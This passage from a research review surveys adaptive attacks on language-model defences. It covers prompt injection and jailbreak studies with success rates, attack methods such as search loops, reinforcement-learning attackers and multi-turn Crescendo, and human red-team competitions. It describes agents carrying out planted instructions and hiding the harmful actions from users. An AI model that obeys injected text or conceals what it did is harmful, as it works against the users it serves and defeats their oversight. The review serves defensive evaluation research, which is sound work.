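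Distinct flaws are also harder to count in AI models. Klees and colleagues could trace thousands of crashes to nine bugs because each patch stopped a specific group of crashes. If a red team finds 500 jailbreak prompts, nobody can apply patches one at a time to learn whether the prompts exploit three weaknesses or 300. A developer who blocks all 500 therefore can't tell how many similar prompts would still work without testing new attacks.

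Developers can still use ordinary security methods on the software around a model. If an agent must never send money without its user's approval, a programmer can enforce that rule in the payment system, where any mistake is a bug that programmers can find and fix. This doesn't help when the text of an answer is itself harmful, because deciding whether to block the answer usually takes another model, which can also make mistakes.

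## Re-tests of language-model defences with attackers that adapt

Developers of language-model defences have usually tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Similar tests had already misled researchers working on image classifiers, and some of the people who exposed those errors later worked on chatbots and agents. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve published defences. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% in most cases, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

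### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after outside material, and RPO adds wording that makes the model more likely to refuse jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks.

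The other two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring a piece of outside text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by a hidden instruction.

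All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate text, scores how close each candidate came to the goal, selects the most promising ones and uses them to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they used only against RPO because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that made five attempts per session, seeing the response and a score each time. Training then adjusted the model to favour what had worked. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
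- The search attacker kept a pool of candidates. One language model rewrote them, another graded the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after at most 800 queries to the target.
- The human attackers were participants in an online competition.

The loop needed no new attack ideas, since researchers or internet users had already described every strategy that Nasr and colleagues noticed in the search results.

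### What the attacks achieved

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate was as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for the search attack. PIGuard resisted best among the filters, but the search attack still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

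These headline figures don't show the large differences between models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate of a fixed attack from AgentDojo, and the second is the success rate of the search attack. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
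| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
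| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested a useless defence on that model would have measured an attack success rate of 0%. The first row also shows that MetaSecAlign's retraining alone cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%.

GPT-5 Mini resisted search attacks better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would break it too, but they have not shown this. PIGuard was relatively strong, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

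Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining four defences on other benchmarks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded every time against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited flaws in the automatic scoring.

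### The human competition

The competition offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants, who between them beat all 40 challenges. In each one, they had to write an injection that made an AgentDojo agent carry out a planted task. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again. Nobody told them whether a defence was running. The scoring favoured short injections, to encourage people to keep experimenting after their first success.

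The participants and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of them, while the search attacker succeeded in 20 (69%). This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario whereas the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attacker, and the other two did worse than it. The competition is therefore good evidence that a large and varied crowd finds attacks that one automated search misses, but much weaker evidence that a typical skilled person would beat the search attacker.

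With MELON running, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models in the challenge, but participants found 69 working injections. A company could accurately report a low success rate per submission even if people had broken its defence in every scenario they tried.

### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, so their twelve successes can't be used to estimate what share of all published defences would fail. They excluded designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads outside material. Instructions hidden in that material can't change the plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues add that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The results therefore mainly concern defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore an attack.

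The researchers also chose, for each defence, the attack they thought most likely to work. This is a reasonable way to test a worst-case claim, since a real attacker can also choose which attack to use. But the 96% against MetaSecAlign and the 100% against Circuit Breakers come from different attacks on different benchmarks, and the researchers warn that such figures are not necessarily comparable. Comparisons within the table are more reliable because every cell uses the same benchmark and search method, although the search results vary a lot from run to run.

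Some of the attackers knew more than an outsider normally would. The search attacker saw each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Anyone can download some of these filters and obtain the same scores, but Model Armor is proprietary. The human participants had less information and still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. Even without knowing how MELON worked, the search attacker succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B, compared with 95% when given a full description.

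### Eight defences against white-box attackers

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result in March 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 scenarios with two agents, one using the small model Vicuna-7B and the other Llama3-8B. They had white-box access and mostly used versions of GCG modified for each defence. Every defence failed more than half the time. The eight included a Protect AI detector and a form of sandwiching, so two teams using different methods broke similar designs.

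Without any defence, plain injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the plain ones did against undefended agents. But the adaptive attacks also contained strings of text that a program had optimised, so this comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agents weaker.

For two defences, Zhan and colleagues compared strings optimised against an undefended agent with strings optimised against the defended one, to separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of adapting to the defence. Against perplexity filtering, which rejects text that looks like gibberish, the non-adapted strings succeeded 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent and the adapted strings 76%. Against paraphrasing, which rewords outside material before the agent reads it, the rates on the Llama agent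 were 8% and 54%. Across both agents and both defences, adaptation raised the success rate by 26 to 52 percentage points.

Stronger attacks may be possible, since these were optimised only for the agent's first action. They worked less well when the agent had to steal data in one step and send it away in a second. But few real attackers have white-box access to both the agent and its defence. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, so their results don't show whether a combination would hold. Nasr and colleagues later reported that their own attacks got past several filters at once.

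### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

The most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks is in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). It tests seven defences, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked, against five fixed and six adaptive attacks on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

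The defences that looked best under fixed attacks had some of the largest increases in attack success rate when attackers adapted. On Qwen3-4B, the highest rate rose from 5.7% to 50% against PIGuard, from 6% to 30% against MELON, and from 4.5% to 25% against MetaSecAlign.

These increases are measured across different sets of cases, because the adaptive attacks ran only on the 40 vulnerable cases mentioned earlier, not on the full 420. In each of the 40, at least one simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, so a defence would probably do worse on them than on the full set, whatever the attack.

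The same selection rule means the study could also have underestimated how vulnerable the defended models are. An attacker who tried all six of the simple fixed attacks used to choose the cases would, by construction, succeed in all 40 against the undefended model, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5%. The adaptive attacks were therefore well short of the worst case.

Comparing the defences within the 40 cases avoids the selection problem. On average, the six adaptive attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 32.1% of the time with no defence, 33.8% with PIGuard and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. Under the fixed attacks, the rates for PIGuard and MetaSecAlign were almost identical, at 3.3% and 3.5%. A buyer relying on the fixed test would have had no reason to prefer MetaSecAlign, even though it was the only one of the two that reduced the success rate of these adaptive attacks.

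### JBShield

An adaptive test can still use a weak attack. JBShield reads a model's internal activity and flags a prompt only when it finds two signals together, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak. Its developers modified GCG to attack it and reported a success rate of 0%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a new attack that suppresses the model's tendency to refuse and weakens the harmful-content signal. The jailbreak signal stays strong, but JBShield lets the prompt through because it needs both signals to flag it.

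Derya and Sunar report a 53.4% success rate on Llama-3-8B for the strongest of their five main configurations. This rate covers only the 88 prompts, out of 100, for which their program produced a finished attack, so 47 prompts were successfully attacked. An earlier version that only weakened the harmful-content signal also succeeded on 47 prompts, but its reported rate was 50% because it produced 94 finished attacks. The final refinement therefore raised the percentage without increasing the number of successful attacks. Both results still contradict the original 0%.

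The attack still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time when Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different amounts of data. JBShield's second component, which tries to steer the model back towards safe behaviour, reduced the success rate in the main configuration to 30.7%.

### What the replacement defences achieved

Both 2026 studies propose a new defence and test it against adaptive attacks. The June study introduces RETA, which trains an agent to check before each tool call that the call follows from the user's request. The training examples come from an attacker model rewarded for both the variety and the success of its attacks. The six adaptive attacks had an average success rate against RETA of 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The agents completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

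RETA did much better than the older defences on the same cases, but the averages make it look stronger than it is. On Qwen3-4B, the best single attack succeeded in three of 40 cases, or 7.5% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 20%). An attacker who could try all six attacks would have succeeded in three to seven cases, depending on how far the successes overlapped.

RETA's developers assume in their threat model that the attacker knows how the defence works. But the target description they gave their strongest attacker, a search program, covers only what the attacker can observe, not how RETA works. They also found that the agent sometimes reasoned that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway.

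Derya and Sunar propose a detector called RTV. It examines three layers of the model instead of one per signal, and flags prompts whose internal patterns differ from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. At a setting meant to produce 5% false alarms, it caught all 164 of their attacks on JBShield. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield needed.

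RTV can be weaker than that 7% suggests, even against attacks that already exist. It detected only 58% of the prompts made by the older attack PAIR, while JBShield detected 77%. The adaptive attack may also contain an error. As printed, its formula rewards the program for moving *away* from the pattern of harmless prompts, the opposite of the stated aim. In a pilot, the attack worked best with the smallest weight on that term. If the experiments used the printed formula, the attack optimised for the wrong thing and the 7% is poor evidence of RTV's robustness. If the formula is a misprint, this objection does not apply.

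No other team appears to have published an attack on RETA or RTV. The evidence for both consists of adaptive tests by their designers, as it did for JBShield before its re-test.

### Does raising the attacker's costs count as a defence?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't think this applies to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day.

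Large attack budgets are reasonable because someone who finds a working injection can send it to thousands of inboxes, so even a long search takes little effort per victim. Small budgets can also hide a failure completely. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker made almost no progress at first, and a tester who stopped then would have concluded that the defence was robust. Midway through training, the attacker found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a precise attack.

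However, much practical security works by making attacks take more resources. Researchers improved Gmail's file-type detector, for example, only so that it would no longer be the easiest part of the system to attack. If every defence fails against an attacker with unlimited resources, testing with such an attacker can't help a company choose between them.

Whether such a defence has been refuted depends on what its developers claimed. A claim that attacks in general have a near-zero success rate is false if an attacker with a realistic budget can raise that rate to 90%. The same result would not by itself disprove a claim that the defence makes attacks ten times as expensive. Few of these developers made claims about cost, but the search results allow a rough check.

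On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search attacker needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working injection. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised this to 14, MELON to 20, PromptGuard to 21, Model Armor to 22, Protect AI to 30 and PIGuard to 46. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate how hard the attacks were, especially against PIGuard. Even so, switching to an undefended GPT-5 Mini raised the median to 58, more than any of the seven defences did, and the agent still completed 72% of its ordinary tasks.

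AgentDojo estimates that a run costs less than six cents. At that rate, 46 runs would cost under $3 and the full 800 under $50, though the attacker would also have to pay for the models that write and grade the injections. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the high success rates did not depend on the full budget.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested defences against both a fixed benchmark and an adaptive attacker with ten attempts. Attack success rates were 8 to 40 percentage points higher with the adaptive attacker, and on one of the two models the fixed benchmark had ranked two defences in the wrong order. Some of this increase may come from the extra attempts rather than from adapting. The team's own combination of input and output defences had the lowest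 attack success rates on both models, but the adaptive attacker still defeated it on up to 45% of the harmful behaviours tested. The combination also raised the rate of mistaken refusals by 10 to 18 points.

Other researchers want to report the attacker's effort alongside every success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes plotting success against the number of arithmetic operations the attack uses. A tester can then read *C*@τ off the curve, which is the amount of computing at which attacks succeed a given share τ of the time. If *C*@50% is 10 units for one defence and 1,000 for another, a buyer can see that the second is much harder to break, even though both eventually fail. Averages can still mislead, because in one case the paper describes, attackers needed more computing overall but some categories of harm remained comparatively easy to reach.

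An attacker's effort is hard to reduce to one number. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing robustness, records queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations separately. It also distinguishes the work of finding an attack prompt from that of sampling answers until one is harmful. Most of the work in GCG is finding the prompt, whereas most of the work in an attack that tries many simple variations is sampling. None of these measures includes the time a person takes to think of a new approach, so a curve that measures effort in compute could make a human attack look almost effortless.

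### Defences outside the model

Some defences have held up under adaptive attack, and they tend to enforce a rule in ordinary software instead of relying on a model to follow it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking. The attacker was a program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

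Such a filter is well suited to secrets because the developer knows in advance exactly what must not appear. Nobody can write an equivalent check for every dangerous piece of advice, and an agent that reads and sends email needs rules about its actions as well as its text.

Progent is a defence that applies rules to an agent's actions from outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. These results are preliminary and come from very few repetitions, and the paper leaves stronger attacks for future work.

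The decrease is a reason for caution. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as well. Either the difference is noise or the adaptive attack was weak, and in either case a better attacker might succeed much more often than 2.6% of the time. Rules can also be too strict or too loose. The same paper cites a later benchmark, AgentDyn, whose developers found that Progent and CaMeL had trouble assigning suitable rules in realistic tasks and blocked legitimate actions.

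## Tests with human attackers, longer exchanges and repeated attempts

Most of the adaptive attackers in the re-tests were programs working within a fixed budget. A person who wants to misuse a chatbot can hold a long conversation, think about why the model refused, and start again. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people who could do all this succeeded far more often than automated single-turn attacks. The human and automated attacks differed in several ways, and later studies have separated the effects of only some of these differences.

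### Red-teamers against six programs

The researchers, mostly at the data company Scale AI, tested four defences built on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, against 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Experienced red-teamers attacked through a chat window and could not see the model's internals. Up to three people could try each behaviour, with at most 30 minutes per person and no notes from the others. The six automated attacks used a single turn, though two of them had access to the model's internals.

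The table covers the three defences on which the team ran every attack. The combined rate counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six programs broke it.

| Defence | Best single program | Six programs combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

People's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of the combined programs. RR and LAT looked about equally strong against the programs, but people broke LAT much more often. Against the fourth defence, the proprietary CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues did not rerun those attacks and may have used a different system prompt.

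Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated attacks directly, because the people had a broader threat model. They could send as many messages as they liked within half an hour and choose among three settings for the randomness of the model's answers. Comments in the study's survey show that some of them went back to an earlier point in a conversation and tried another approach. The gap between human and automated results therefore reflects a combination of human skill, longer conversations, adaptation to the model's replies and repeated attempts. Human red teaming also cost orders of magnitude more, and Li and colleagues accept that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

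About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't show that the attacks needed more than one, because nobody asked the red-teamers to try with a single message and many of their tactics were designed for conversation. The team suggests testing a single-turn limit in a future experiment.

Human testers can miss weaknesses too. In a separate experiment, red-teamers tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove that knowledge. They beat the combined programs by 25.6 points but succeeded less often than in any of the HarmBench tests, even though they had no 30-minute limit. None had technical experience in biosecurity, so a specialist might have done better.

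### Repeating the same attack

CAISI's agent-hijacking study, published in January 2025 and updated that December, measured the effects of new attacks and repeated attempts separately. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked an AgentDojo agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They developed their attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%.

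Testing on held-out tasks makes it unlikely that the attack worked only on the cases its designers had practised on. It also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. Long conversations can't explain the 70-point increase, because the attacker only plants text for the agent to read. But unlike the old attack, the new one was written by skilled people and aimed at this particular model, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from skill and how much from adaptation.

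In the repetition test, running the same attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The test covered five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and success rates differed sharply between tasks.

Those differences explain why repetition achieved less than the formula with one shared chance predicts. If task *i* has success chance *p*ᵢ and the average chance is *p̄*, then

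average of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)^*k*.

The left side is the average success rate across the tasks after *k* attempts, and the right side is the rate the formula predicts from the average single-attempt success rate alone. For *k* > 1, the two are equal only if every task has the same chance of success. To take invented numbers, suppose the chances for the five tasks were 95%, 85%, 65%, 40% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 independent attempts, the first four tasks almost certainly succeed and the last still fails, so the average is 80%, whereas a tester who knew only the 57% would predict success on all five.

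The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on whether they want a specific harmful answer or would accept any. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) compares attempts spread over randomly chosen requests with attempts that all target one request. It assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, which describes values between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.5 and 4.5, the average chance is 10%, but many requests have a chance close to zero. An attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen requests once each then has about a 0.003% chance of failing every time, compared with about 20% for an attacker who makes all 100 attempts on one randomly chosen request.

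Researchers disagree about which distribution to use. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution instead and argues that success doesn't follow the simple power law reported in earlier work. The choice matters most when a tester extrapolates from 100 attempts to 10,000, because the result depends on requests that have hardly ever succeeded, and the tester has the least data on those.

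A large number of attempts can also contain very little variety. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off. The attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processed them in batches. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses.

Some attackers, such as those who sell jailbreaks, need an attack to work reliably rather than just once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times.

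### Retrying with feedback

CAISI sent the same attack each time in its repetition test, whereas Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let the attacker learn between attempts. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make a model break a rule, for example by revealing a password or accepting a research paper that scored too low. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. A short program checked the defender's output after each round.

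The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have shown almost no successful attacks on any of the three models and little difference between them. Success was still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show the maximum rates. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the ICML site gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, instead of 7.9% to 16.8%. It describes the same scenarios and number of contests, so the difference probably comes from a change in scoring.

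The defender starts each of the 15 rounds with no memory of earlier ones, although the title calls the benchmark "multi-turn". Only the attacker sees what happened before, so the rounds are closer to 15 separate chats with someone taking notes than to one long conversation.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the notes mattered by running a control on three scenarios. With access to its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests. Without them, it won none of 36, although it still had 15 attempts in each. Because the number of attempts stayed the same, this is the clearest measurement of adaptation in any of these studies, but the sample is small. The true success rate without notes could be almost 10%. Claude was also the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so a weaker attacker may gain little from feedback.

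### Does a longer conversation help the attacker?

Jain and colleagues also tested a defender that kept earlier rounds in memory. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% with its instructions unchanged, and to 14.8% when they were rewritten for a continuing conversation. A model that has already refused a suspicious request may be more likely to refuse the next one.

Most of the first decrease came from one of the three scenarios, where the attacker tried to get an account number into a list of tasks. The attacker's wins there fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. They stayed at 5 of 18 in the scenario about a forged review score and fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario. Memory can protect a model, but three scenarios are too few to tell how often it does.

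Studies of jailbreaks have usually found the opposite effect. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker, succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. But each extra turn also gave the attacker another reply to learn from and another attempt, so the 51-point difference combines the effects of conversation, adaptation and retries. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims, and the multi-turn attacks exposed more weaknesses. However, a different system wrote the single-turn prompts, so some of the difference may come from how well the prompts were written.

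*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these factors by running five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, while the smaller allowed ten, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. On four target models, the success rates of three attacks were between 12 and 36 percentage points lower under the smaller budget. One of them, CoA, fell from 81.1% to 45.9% against GPT-5. Much of the apparent gain from conversation in these three attacks came from longer searching.

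The other two attacks hardly depended on the larger budget. Crescendo, which leads the model on gradually, lost at most about three points and sometimes gained. When Zhang and colleagues compared all five attacks under the smaller budget and a common scoring rule, Crescendo ranked first and XTeaming second on three of the four models, and the order was reversed on GPT-5. Both attacks base each message on the model's previous reply, while the other three use messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why these two did better, which would fit Jain's control result, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

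Long conversations can also defeat defences designed for single messages. GradSafe detects unsafe prompts by calculating how a model's parameters would change if the model were trained to comply with a prompt. It then compares the direction of that change with the direction typical of unsafe prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied GradSafe to the user's side of conversations, scoring a few messages at a time and keeping the highest score. The attacks were 537 human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues had published.

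They measured performance by the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With three messages at a time, the detector achieved 0.98 when a language model had written the harmless conversations, and 0.76 when they came from WildChat's records of real users. The alarm threshold chosen on the artificial conversations caused false alarms on 9% of them and on 91% of the real ones. The artificial conversations were also shorter, which explains part of the difference. Testers can easily generate harmless text too, and using it here made a detector that was almost unusable on real conversations look excellent.

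The detector did best, at 0.81, when it scored one message at a time, apparently because harmless messages dilute the signal from a harmful one. On successful Crescendo attacks, which a program had written, it did no better than chance with single messages (0.50). With three messages it scored 0.31, which means that it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The detector was therefore better at catching human attacks than these automated ones. Crescendo's messages look harmless because the dangerous content appears in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read.

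### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest test with human attackers in this group was a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The company Gray Swan AI ran it with several leading AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 models by planting text in e-mails, web pages, code and other material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply.

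Participants found at least one successful attack against every model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Published totals for the number of attempts differ. The exact count, after the organisers removed duplicates, is 271,588, which the paper's abstract rounds to 272,000. The paper's introduction gives "240K+", and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives more than 250,000. Both figures are consistent with the exact count and may come from earlier counts.

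What counts as an attempt affects the success rate much more. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues calculate their published rates from all attempts, so an attack that worked but nobody submitted counts as a failure.

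#### What 0.5% means

A rate per attempt is an average over all attempts by this group, many of whom were beginners. Nasr and colleagues warn that such averages can understate human attackers' ability, because inexperienced people and spammers may submit most of the attacks. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. An expert's rate could be well above 0.5%. The data also can't be used to work out how often a particular attack would succeed if repeated, because the organisers removed exact duplicates.

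The 0.5% is also an average over very different scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect about seven scenarios with no successful attack, but there were 24. Some of this difference may be due to people spending more time on some scenarios than others, but it fits the pattern in CAISI's five tasks, where a few kinds of attack succeed often and others hardly ever. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

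The headline rates are also lower because an attack counts as a success only if the agent hides the harmful action in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the standard for the final reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the attempts in which it performed the action met that standard. A company that cares about a stolen file whether or not the agent mentions it should expect more failures than the headline rates suggest.

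#### What a break of every model means

Participants broke every model, which refutes any claim of complete resistance under these conditions but gives little idea of how hard each model was to break. With 12,000 independent attempts, they would have had about a 95% chance of breaking a model even if each attempt had only a 1 in 4,000 chance of working. A large enough competition will break almost any imperfect system, so this result alone can't help a buyer choose between models.

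The rates per attempt are more useful for that purpose. Most models faced 130 to 160 people, participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship to the success rate. The seventeenfold difference between the most and least resistant models is therefore probably real, although the exact figures depend on who took part.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates could easily be lower than what a skilled and well-informed attacker would achieve, because the competition lasted only three weeks, the agent had to conceal what it had done, and the rates average good attacks with bad ones. The organisers switched off the extra filters that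 some companies use, which would raise the rates compared with a real product.

### Dividing up the gap

None of these studies supports a statement such as "half of the difference between human and automated tests is due to skill". The best evidence for each factor comes from a different experiment:

| Factor | Closest measurement | Change in success rate | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | CAISI, same attacks run 25 times | 57% to 80% | Five tasks, one model |
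| Adaptation | Jain and colleagues, with and without notes | 0% to 36% | Three scenarios, mostly one attacker |
| Conversation | Jain and colleagues, defender with and without memory | 57% to 31% | Mostly one scenario |
| Human skill | Li and colleagues, people against programs | 20 to 65 points higher | Includes the other three factors |

These numbers can't be added or subtracted, because the models, tasks and attackers all differ. The factors also affect one another. For example, notes are useless to an attacker who gets only one attempt, and a conversation gives the attacker more to learn from. Repetition and adaptation clearly can raise success rates by a lot. Conversation raises them in some tests and lowers them in others, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of human skill.

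An experiment could separate these effects by testing every combination of three choices. The attacker would be a person or a program, would send single messages or hold a conversation, and would either see the model's replies or write everything in advance. All eight conditions would use the same model, harmful goals, level of access and scoring. The researchers would record success after one, five and 25 attempts to measure the effect of repetition within each condition. They would assign people to conditions at random and never give anyone the same goal twice, because people remember what worked.

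The researchers would also have to decide what counts as an equal budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two automated attacks the same limit of five responses per goal. This is reasonable for programs, but a person thinks for much longer between messages and costs far more per attempt. If the researchers reported success against both the number of responses and the money spent, readers could compare attacks on either basis.

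Such an experiment would be feasible. Four of the eight conditions need people. With 100 goals per condition and the 30-minute limit that Li and colleagues used, those four would take at most 200 hours per model, less than the 240 hours the same team spent on its biology questions. A hundred goals per condition would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two conditions. Detecting smaller effects, or differences in how the factors combine, would require more people or more goals.

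## Checks on automatic scoring, and errors in the other direction

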